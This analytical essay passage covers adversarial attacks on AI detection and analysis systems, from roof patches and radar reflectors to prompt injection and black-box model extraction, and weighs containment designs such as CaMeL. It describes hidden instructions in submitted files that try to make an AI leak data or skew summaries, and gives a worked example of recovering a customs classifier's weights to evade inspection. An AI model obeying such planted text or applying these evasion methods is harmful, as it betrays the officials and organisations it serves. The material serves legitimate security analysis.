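Two studies from 2026 again tested printed patches from the air, with somewhat different results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put a patch just over a metre long on the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's limit of 100 feet (30 metres).

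The roof patches still worked. On a side street, the detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park filmed from the drone, it fell to between 21% and 75%. If the detector's normal confidence were 0.9 and its threshold for flagging a vehicle were 0.5, a fall to a quarter of normal would hide the car, but a fall to three-quarters would leave the confidence at about 0.67, high enough to flag it.

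Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an older detector, with full knowledge of it. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, while the computed pattern cut it by 73%, so some of the effect outdoors may come from covering the roof. The arrangement that worked best digitally, with strips laid around the car, cut confidence by 86% but did worse than the roof patch outdoors, so an attacker who relied on the digital results would have chosen the less effective one.

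Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, support RAND more strongly. They measured the colours a particular printer could produce and computed patterns using only those. They also allowed for the detail that a camera loses with height. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels across, and detail finer than a pixel blurs away no matter how well it is printed.

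Shrestha and colleagues simulated a decal attack on a model that labels every pixel of an image. With the camera 19 to 30 metres up, the decal made the model lose 69% of the vehicles it had picked out correctly, but at 50 to 63 metres it lost only 3.6%. The decals hardly affected the four object detectors they tried, where the computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the effect of a control decal of the same size. They detected no effect with real printed decals, but that test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

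Another of their simulations helps explain the gap between digital and physical results. They computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and every pattern succeeded on its own image. A single pattern designed to work for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. An attacker who paints a roof has to choose the pattern before anyone takes the picture, and so cannot fit it to that picture as someone editing a digital image can.

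Earlier field results were also mixed. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues fooled an overhead detector with physical patches on and around cars, while Hartnett and colleagues found doing so much harder than earlier work had implied. Hartnett also co-wrote the RAND study, so his result is not independent support for it.

RAND's limit of 100 feet is therefore too low as a general rule, at least for an attacker who knows the detector. The broader finding, that patches are much less effective on a real roof than in computer tests, is well supported. Neither of the 2026 studies tested satellite images or aircraft at 25,000 feet, where the sceptics' case should be strongest.

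### Radar reflectors and altered voices

RAND's radar experiment was entirely simulated. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes a moving sensor receives, and works at night and through vegetation. A corner reflector, a cheap metal object with three faces, returns a strong echo that appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added the computed echo of a foot-wide reflector to the centre of each vehicle. They scored the model by mean average precision, which measures how well it finds vehicles and identifies their types on a scale from 0 to 100%.

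The model's score fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56% on vehicles that carried them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor tactic, because retraining can counter them and a cluster of bright spots invites a closer look.

But the American forces would first have to realise that they were missing vehicles. Zhang and colleagues admit that the time this takes varies widely and depends partly on luck. The retraining result also covers only reflectors at the centre of the vehicle, and an enemy could move them. In the meantime, a cheap metal reflector would have cut the system's score by almost half.

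For intercepted communications, the team attacked a program that identifies who is speaking. The program recognised the speakers in a set of Mandarin recordings 82% of the time. A computed attack, which adds static too faint to hear, reduced that to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners couldn't hear, seriously reduced accuracy. Turning down the volume had little effect, leaving accuracy at 75%.

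On these figures the crude methods beat the computed attack, as the sceptics would predict. But the comparison is unfair, because the computed attack's inventors designed it to fool speech-to-text software, and it made speaker identification less accurate only as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues also describe FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack built for speaker recognition, which needs only the target system's responses and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played over the air. They caution that researchers usually run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When they sent their own recordings over a radio, even the unaltered ones arrived too noisy to transcribe. They still conclude that attacks on audio systems may be approaching practical use, which is much less sceptical than the study's headline.

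### Several sensors, and the missing decoys

The scenario gives the American forces three kinds of sensor, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on one will not fool the others. A printed patch, for instance, does nothing to radar. They drew their lessons from the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and did not test their argument by experiment.

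The car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. By RAND's reading, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system track each object over time, regardless of how it currently classifies the object.

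The crash is a reasonable warning about combining sensors badly, but it is weak evidence that combining them well would defeat an enemy, because nobody was trying to fool the car. Someone hiding a launcher could also combine several cheap measures, such as netting against cameras, reflectors against radar, and radio silence.

The study's largest omission is decoys. Zhang and colleagues considered only attempts to hide, a choice they attribute to limited time and resources and to their sponsor's preference. They say that decoys remain possible against all three kinds of sensor. The omission also affects their advice on combining sensors, which accounts for hiding but not for decoys. If forces act on a detection from any one sensor, an enemy who wants to hide has to defeat all three, but a decoy has to fool only one. If they wait for two sensors to agree, decoys become harder to use and hiding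 becomes easier. The study's finding that attacks pose less risk than academic research implies therefore shouldn't be extended to decoys such as inflatable tanks.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

The tyres Russia laid on its military aircraft may be the clearest wartime example of the cheap deception that sceptics expect. A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). By October 2024, Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer.

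In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres on Russian warplanes as an example of how to confuse a machine. With tyres on the wings, she said, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) interpreted this as a reference to weapons that compare what they see with a stored image of the target.

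Russia hasn't explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, so their purpose is inferred. Business Insider recalled that some observers thought they were shields when they first appeared. According to the news site Aussiedlerbote, a NATO official told CNN that the alliance suspected the tyres were a defence against drones, but it was unclear whether they had any effect. Moore described how tyres affect computer vision models in general. In the quoted remarks, she gave no test results and named no weapon that had missed because of them.

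Aircraft losses don't settle the question either. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated 11 Russian strategic bombers on 1 June 2025. Learning anything about tyres from that raid would require knowing which of the bombers carried them and whether people or software picked the targets.

If the tyres do work, they expose a weakness in another part of RAND's argument. Zhang and colleagues say that once a defender discovers an attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that specific example. Xataka On notes that the Russians could then put some other object on the wings. They could use anything already at the airfield, but the defender would need new pictures and another round of training.

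### Text needs no physical delivery

Most of the obstacles in RAND's study are physical, such as a printer getting the colours wrong or an aircraft flying too high, but an email reaches a language model exactly as its author wrote it. Zhang and colleagues set digital attacks aside because the enemy would first have to break into the network. Litigants, however, routinely send digital text to courts, where a clerk may give it to an AI system to summarise.

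The sceptics' own reasoning then gives grounds to expect attacks. If adversaries prefer the easiest method that works, writing a plain-language instruction into a document is an obvious choice, since it requires neither computing gradients nor printing anything. The attacker may also be able to test the instruction on a commercial assistant built on the same model, whereas someone planning to hide a tank from a military detector cannot easily test against that detector.

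## The case for assuming the system will be fooled and limiting the damage

Many security engineers assume that any language model that reads documents from strangers will eventually be fooled by one, so they concentrate on limiting what a fooled model can do. David C made the case for this approach in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security.

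SQL injection is an old way of attacking websites. A carelessly written site builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command may be able to read or change the whole database. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

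Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions and a stranger's document reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark the document as data, or train the model to give their instructions priority. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but they don't build the separation into the model's basic operation. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

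This argument rests on how the models work, so it doesn't prove that better training will fail, but the tests so far support it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to them.

In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security (CIS) warned American state and local governments that prompt injection was probably a growing threat to them. When CIS (2026) announced the report, it said that attackers had already used the technique to steal data, but Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples as proofs of concept. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked prompt injection first among threats to language model applications in August 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat,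 OWASP report finds*. The case for limiting the damage therefore rests more on what researchers have shown to be possible than on recorded attacks.

### What each measure stops

Least privilege means giving a system access only to what its task requires. David C passes on a simple version from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, however persuasive the email was.

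AI systems that query government databases can easily show users records they aren't allowed to see. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer questions by querying databases in *Data Agents Under Attack*. Many of these systems connect through one shared account, which can read far more than most of their users are permitted to. In one of the study's illustrations, a user asks for sample rows from every tax table and receives taxpayers' personal records.

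Dongol shows that the timing of the restriction matters. In his example, Alice's assistant looks up her account number and then summarises an email containing an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. The instruction fails if the assistant loses web access when it opens the email, but if it loses access any later, it may already have followed the instruction.

To say exactly what counts as a leak, Dongol compares the assistant with a reference version that carries out the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. Let V(e, s) be what the attacker sees after sending the real assistant a message e when the user's private data is s. Let R(e, s) be what the attacker would see from the reference version. The assistant is "relatively secure" if, for any two values s and s′ of the private data:

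if V(e, s) ≠ V(e, s′) for some message e, then R(e′, s) ≠ R(e′, s′) for some message e′

An assistant passes this test if a planted instruction can't make it reveal anything that an honest message couldn't. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who tricks it into sending the calendar gains nothing he couldn't have gotten by requesting a meeting. Dongol proved that an assistant passes if, before it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action and that the attacker can't time the assistant's replies. An assistant that refuses to do anything also passes, so the test doesn't measure usefulness.

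Human approval covers actions that the system must still be able to take, such as CIS's examples of running code and erasing data. The person has to approve the exact action. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the system records only that it may send one message. A planted instruction then makes the system use that permission to send her private data, and her own reply never goes out. Tired or overloaded people may also approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

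Screening tries to remove planted instructions before the model reads them, as a Brazilian court's filter does with filings. It stops crude and familiar attacks, but David C is wary of filters that block known phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Suppose a filter misses 1% of independently written versions. A litigant who can file only one document has a 1% chance of getting an instruction through, while someone who can submit 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 99 or so blocked versions would leave traces, so David C also recommends keeping logs and investigating failed attempts.

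The most ambitious measure separates planning from reading. One component decides what to do without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but cannot act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want such designs to ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action once a model has read it.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It develops a proposal that Simon Willison made in 2023 to use two language models with different powers. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a simple task, in which a user wants to send Bob a message and his address is somewhere in a chat channel:

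1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, have the reading model find Bob's address, and send the message there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the channel's messages to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
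4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before the interpreter uses a tool, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or refuses the action.

An attacker who plants an instruction in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the interpreter opened the channel. But the instruction could make the reading model return the wrong address, and the program would then send Bob's message to the attacker. The labels are meant to prevent this. A policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources would block the message, since the address came from the channel. It would also block the message when nobody is attacking and the address really is Bob's.

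### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists results for CaMeL with two models:

| Model | Banking tasks completed | Office | Messaging | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
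| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

The security results are excellent, but they come from a fixed set of attacks, and Dongol points out that benchmarks can't rule out a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a similar design with a formally verified interpreter, describes holes in CaMeL's defences.

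The loss in task completion varies a great deal. CaMeL failed nearly all the travel tasks with Gemini, but security probably didn't require this, since TACIT, the design that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents, completed 64% of them with the same model and also blocked every attack. With o4-mini, however, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four groups.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no planted instructions, and it completed 49. CaMeL and their own extension both refused 17 others for breaking security policies. Both failed on another 22 because the program written by the planning model didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might improve. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw,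 a rival design. SecureClaw's developers ran that comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so it may not show CaMeL at its best.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks arise because its planning model must decide how to handle a tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary assistant can look at the output first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, therefore had to supply full descriptions of each tool's output format. Writing those descriptions is a modest, one-time job, but planning for every situation that might arise is harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. Summarising a file needs only a few steps, but CaMeL would be poorly suited to an investigation in which each finding determines the next search.

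If p is the chance of a successful injection, L the loss it would cause in an ordinary system and L′ the loss in a contained one, then containment is worthwhile when p × (L − L′) is greater than its cost. Nobody can estimate p well. An organisation can skip the estimate and assume that the system will be fooled, but only if the possible loss is so large that even a small p would justify the cost. That is plausible for an assistant that can erase records and much less plausible for one that tidies up meeting notes.

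CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they can't detect a missing step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs, so it can enforce a rule such as "always get approval before disconnecting a computer", or reject a program that opens an incident report and never resolves it. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected because the researchers deliberately chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express.

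### A planted instruction in a submitted file

Suppose an official in a licensing office asks an AI assistant to summarise a file that a company has submitted. The assistant can also search other companies' files, edit records, send email and open web pages. The last page of the file contains an instruction, in white text that a person can't see, for any AI system reading it to do something for the company.

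Under CaMeL, the planning model receives only the official's request. It writes a program that opens the file, has the reading model summarise it, and shows the official the summary. The result depends on the instructions in the hidden text.

| Request in the hidden text | Result under CaMeL |
|---|---|
| Email a competitor's file to the company | Blocked: the program has no email step and the reading model has no tools |
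| Open a web address that contains confidential data | Blocked for the same reason |
| Mark the application as approved | Blocked: the program doesn't edit any records |
| Put an instruction in the summary for the next AI system that reads it | Not blocked, unless that system also treats the summary as untrusted |
| Leave a safety violation out of the summary | Not blocked |

An ordinary assistant with the same tools might do all five. The protection is weaker if the official asks the system to compare the file with a confidential inspection report. If one reading model receives both documents, the hidden text could make it copy parts of the report into a draft reply to the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the text a reading model writes can still leak any confidential material the model receives.

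### Why blocking actions does not protect judgements

The main objection to relying on this approach for AI analysis systems is that an attack can succeed without a safety violation. The official wants a judgement about what the file contains, and the company probably gains more from a favourable summary than from a stolen email. Dongol's test doesn't detect a false summary shown only to the official, because the summary reveals nothing to the company. Human approval of actions doesn't help either, because the system takes no action that anyone could refuse.

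Wang and colleagues found that commercial products were much better protected against hijacking than against misleading evidence. In May 2026 they tested Databricks Genie Code, an assistant for analysing company data, trying each attack technique 25 times. Five of the six hijacking techniques failed every time, and the sixth worked once. But two techniques that planted misleading evidence each succeeded in 80% of trials. Against an assistant in Google's BigQuery, the same two techniques succeeded in 84% and 88% of trials.

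These two techniques exploit conflicts between sources. The attacker might upload a document with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5, which contradicts the database's instruction to use the figures as stored. The systems had no rule for choosing between sources and often favoured documents over tables, or whichever policy document seemed newer or more detailed. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. They didn't test CaMeL, and they gave BigQuery the planted evidence as plain text, so the results show what happens once a model has read it. The results are still good evidence that a system can resist unauthorised actions and remain easy to mislead.

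Having a separate model read each document can confine a false judgement to that document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a recruitment tool that does this with CVs, where each model may return only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. A planted instruction can raise its author's score but can't lower anyone else's. They note that a candidate could also raise their score by submitting a particularly good-looking CV. But a false CV leaves evidence that an employer can check, whereas a manipulated model might return 15 years of experience for a CV that lists three.

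### Tracing claims to their sources

Defenders of these designs can reply that the system should show where each claim came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for the recruitment tool, so that an employer can check the 15 years against the CV. They also describe a stricter version for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The language model only selects relevant passages from the official leaflet, and the chatbot displays them unchanged, so it can't invent a sentence. Wang and colleagues also recommend recording the authority of each source. Analysts could then give the stored definition of revenue priority over a newly uploaded file.

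Tracing works well against invented claims if someone checks the sources, but it works badly against omissions. An attacker could still make the medicine chatbot omit a warning, and every passage it displayed would be genuine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same weakness in a tool that recommends products from customer reviews, where citations can support the praise for one product without revealing that the tool unfairly passed over another. Reviewers can also learn which passages the tool cites and write more like them.

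A source can also be false. A link to page 12 shows only that the company claimed to have passed an inspection. Verifying that claim requires the inspectorate's records.

Finally, checking summaries takes time, which the assistant was supposed to save. An official can confirm every claim in a summary and still miss a violation on page 140 that the summary left out. To find it, the official has to read the file, or at least search it for violations without relying on the model that wrote the summary. Reading only a random sample of files in full would take less time. If the official reads one file in ten and always notices an omission, a group that submits 20 manipulated files has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, but a company that submits only one has a 90% chance of escaping.

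## How an outsider finds the blind spots of a closed system

People who expect attacks on AI analysis systems and people who doubt such attacks are worthwhile disagree partly about how much an adversary has to know. An outsider without a copy of the model can work only from the system's answers. For some methods, the outsider only needs to see whether the system raised a flag. Others require the score behind the flag, or examples for which the outsider already knows the right answer.

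The methods also differ in how many queries, or test inputs, the outsider must send. If an online service replies in a tenth of a second, 10,000 queries take about 17 minutes, but sending that many to an airport screening system would take 10,000 flights. Developers can use these methods on their own systems more easily, since nobody limits their queries or grows suspicious of them.

### The cheapest input that escapes a flag

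Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, described the outsider's problem in terms of cost. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, which they thought was rarely true. Their attacker knows which features the classifier looks at, has one input that it flags and one that it doesn't, and can ask about any others. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier flags input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be what it costs the attacker to use x. The attacker's problem is then:

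minimise a(x), subject to c(x) = 0

A spammer would most like to send the email with the best sales pitch, x*. Every change to that email makes it less effective, so the cost is:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. It would be higher for removing the product's name, for instance, than for removing most other words.

Lowd and Meek solved this problem for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. Suppose first that the features can take any value. The attacker changes the flagged input's features one at a time to match the unflagged one until the flag disappears, which shows that the last feature changed matters. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range of values for that feature to find an input at the threshold, where a tiny change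 flips the answer. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features separately and measures how large a change flips the answer. Features that need a smaller change have larger weights.

Once the attacker knows the weights, it should change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because getting the same reduction from any other feature would cost more. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can bring the cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, and that the number of queries stays manageable as features are added. Halving is efficient because ten halvings reduce the uncertainty about a thousandfold.

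Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, need a different method. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether one word ever affects the answer can be impractically hard. The attacker doesn't need to know this. It can start from the unflagged email and keep undoing changes made to the original message, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the email stays unflagged. If all changes count equally, the
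result never needs more than twice as many as the best disguise.

Some classifiers are much harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets through only two inputs, and the attacker already has the less useful one. Finding the other takes luck or an exhaustive search. They also admit that letting the attacker submit any input is an idealisation. A spammer can come close to doing this, but a traveller can't easily take a trip with an arbitrary combination of fare, route and booking history.

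### Searching an image model with only its final answer

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) extended this kind of search to large image models, which are far from linear. Most earlier attacks started with an image the model got right and changed it until the model failed. The paper's Boundary Attack starts with an image that already gets a wrong answer, which can be random noise, and gradually makes it resemble the image the attacker wants to use.

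At each step, the program makes a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the desired picture, then moves it slightly closer. The program keeps the new image if the model still gives the wrong answer; otherwise, it goes back and tries another change. If each successful step closes 1% of the remaining distance, 69 successful steps halve it. The steps have to get smaller as the image approaches the desired picture, so the final improvements are slow.

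The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per picture to finish against ResNet-50, a standard image model. At a tenth of a second per query, that takes 33 hours. A leading attack with full access to the model used about 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, but its changes to the picture were no smaller. But the outsider can stop much earlier. In one run, after about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only a cat in an image that the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

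Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Clarifai returned scores as well as names, but the attack used only the names. These models were harder to fool. Measured by squared error, most of the changes were at least ten thousand times larger than the smallest ones. Some left slightly visible noise, although most of the altered pictures still looked almost identical to the originals. The paper shows that the attack can work on a closed commercial product, but it gives only five examples for each model and no overall success rate.

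The attack also got past a defence that hides a model's gradients, because it doesn't use gradients. Later researchers have reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that also uses only a model's final answers. It beat four other attacks on six image models while using few queries.

All this effort produces one altered image. The attacker needs to control its pixels and has to start again for the next image. That suits someone uploading a banned picture, but it is of little use to someone trying to hide a lorry from a satellite.

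### Training a proxy on the target's answers

An outsider who expects to attack many times can use its queries to build a proxy model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this without the target's training data:

1. The attacker collects a few examples of the kind of input that the target handles, asks the target to label them and trains a proxy on the answers.
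2. For each example x, it computes the small change that would most affect the proxy's answer, and makes that change: x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)). Here F is the proxy's score for the label that the target gave, and λ sets the size of the change.
3. It asks the target to label the new examples, retrains the proxy on everything collected so far, and repeats the second step.
4. Once the proxy is good enough, it computes misleading inputs on the proxy and sends them to the target.

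The second step concentrates the queries where the answers change. When Papernot and colleagues queried with random noise instead, their proxies failed to learn.

To test whether an outsider could find a model's blind spots, researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers. The model MetaMind trained was about 95% accurate and returned only labels. The researchers then drew 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad and doubled the number of examples in each of six rounds, reaching 6,400. They used MetaMind's labels for these examples to train a proxy model. The proxy recognised only 67% of digits, but MetaMind's model misclassified 79% of the misleading images computed using the proxy. When the researchers started with 150 digits from a standard test set instead, MetaMind's model misclassified 84%. Similar attacks succeeded against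 models hosted by Amazon and Google 96% and 89% of the time.

A proxy therefore doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it errs in the same directions as the target. In a test on traffic signs, attacks built with a proxy that was 60% accurate transferred at least as well as attacks built with proxies that were 71% accurate. The proxy also doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regressions could serve as proxies for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

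The doubling can require many labels, but an attacker can limit the number by building on only a random selection of examples in later rounds. Someone who started with 100 examples, doubled them for three rounds and then added 400 in each of the next three would need 2,000 labels, instead of the 6,400 needed to double them in all six rounds.

These transfer rates depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. In the MetaMind results, the attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. In a test on their own model, Papernot and colleagues found that about 22% of attacks transferred when the limit was 25%, and about 85% when it was 50%. A person could still read the altered digits, but a spy who can only paint a roof can change much less of the image. The targets were also small classifiers from 2016, so the figures are weak evidence about transfer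 between today's large commercial models, which take far more varied inputs.

### Solving for the model from its scores

An outsider who can see precise scores may be able to skip the rough proxy and copy the model exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call this model extraction. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted total into a probability:

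score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

Here w is the list of weights and β is the intercept, the total when every feature is zero. An attacker can invert the formula by taking the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which equals w · x + β. Each score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one intercept, so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal all of them.

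Suppose a customs office scores shipments on two features: x₁, how many days late the paperwork is, and x₂, how far the shipment strayed from the usual route, in hundreds of kilometres. A smuggler who can see the scores sends three harmless test shipments.

| Days late (x₁) | Detour in hundreds of km (x₂) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.269 | −1 |

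The first shipment gives the intercept, −2. A day's delay raises the log-odds from −2 to 1, so its weight is 3, and a detour of 100 km raises them from −2 to −1, so its weight is 1. The whole model is:

log-odds = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2

If the office inspects everything with a score above 0.5, it inspects a shipment when 3x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2. The smuggler can now calculate whether any shipment will be inspected. If the route requires a detour of 100 km, the paperwork can be up to eight hours late without triggering an inspection. If the paperwork is on time, the detour can be up to 200 km.

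Now suppose the smuggler sees only whether the office inspects a shipment. From the same three queries, the smuggler learns that a day's delay leads to an inspection and a 100 km detour doesn't. Ten more queries, each halving the range of possible delays, find the longest safe delay to within a thousandth of a day. Two more find a detour long enough to cause an inspection, and another 11 halvings find the longest safe detour with similar precision. This takes 26 queries in total instead of three. The smuggler can avoid inspection without knowing the scores, which these queries can't determine because weights of 6 and 2 with an intercept of −4 would lead to the same inspections.

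Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern with real datasets. They needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression when the system returned scores, and about 2,050 when it returned only labels and they used Lowd and Meek's search. At the lowest price Google then allowed for such queries, 50 cents per thousand, even the larger number would cost only about a dollar. For small neural networks, they needed 5,410 queries on average with scores to make copies that matched the original on more than 99.9% of tests. With labels alone, 108,200 queries produced a match of about 99% and would cost about $54. Withholding scores therefore does little to make the attack unaffordable, but it gives the operator many more queries in which to notice something odd, which is its main benefit.

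Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. With the customs scores rounded to 0.12, 0.73 and 0.27, the smuggler would calculate weights of 2.99 and 1.00. In the experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places did not make models like these any harder to copy. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than one using labels alone. Rounding conceals more when the model is very confident, since 0.001 and 0.004 both become 0.00.

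Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, require another approach. Each path through the tree ends in a score, and Tramèr and colleagues used that score to recognise the path. They found the questions by changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to change. They copied a publicly available tree called IRS Tax Patterns perfectly with 29,609 queries, but would have needed 101,057 if they had been unable to submit forms with some answers left blank. Refusing incomplete forms, where the operator can, would slow the attack considerably without hiding anything from ordinary users.

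Tramèr and colleagues attacked public models and ones they had trained themselves, and they usually knew the type of model, which made the attack easier. The largest neural network in their main tests had 2,225 parameters, whereas a modern language model has billions, so nobody could make enough queries to copy one exactly if each parameter required a similar number. A deployed model may also change during the attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers keep training models on data collected while the models are in use, in which case answers collected months apart may come from different models.

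### Paying people to find confident mistakes

To find a blind spot, an outsider has to notice what many errors have in common, such as images the model misreads or shipments it fails to flag. The most useful errors are those the model makes with high confidence, because an operator is likely to send only low-confidence cases to a person.

Errors that a system makes confidently are hard to find by checking its answers at random. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, considers a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of pages. If the company's classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, a checker would have to read around 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page the classifier had missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms. Checking the cases where the classifier is unsure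 finds more errors, but it leaves out the confident ones.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The first version worked badly because workers had to wait up to a few hours for someone to check each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the system began to show them the classifier's answer immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

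The final version had a separate task for each of the two kinds of error. It paid workers one cent for every five pages and more for confident mistakes, up to 50 cents for a page the classifier had misjudged with complete confidence. For hate speech, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a sample that deliberately included many uncertain cases. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors workers found were harmful pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

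The comparison probably overstates the workers' success. They saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% excludes pages they tried and abandoned. The number of confident errors is more impressive, since the usual sample consisted mostly of near misses. Attenberg and colleagues also found that the errors followed patterns a model could learn, which suggests that the workers had discovered whole subjects the classifier missed.

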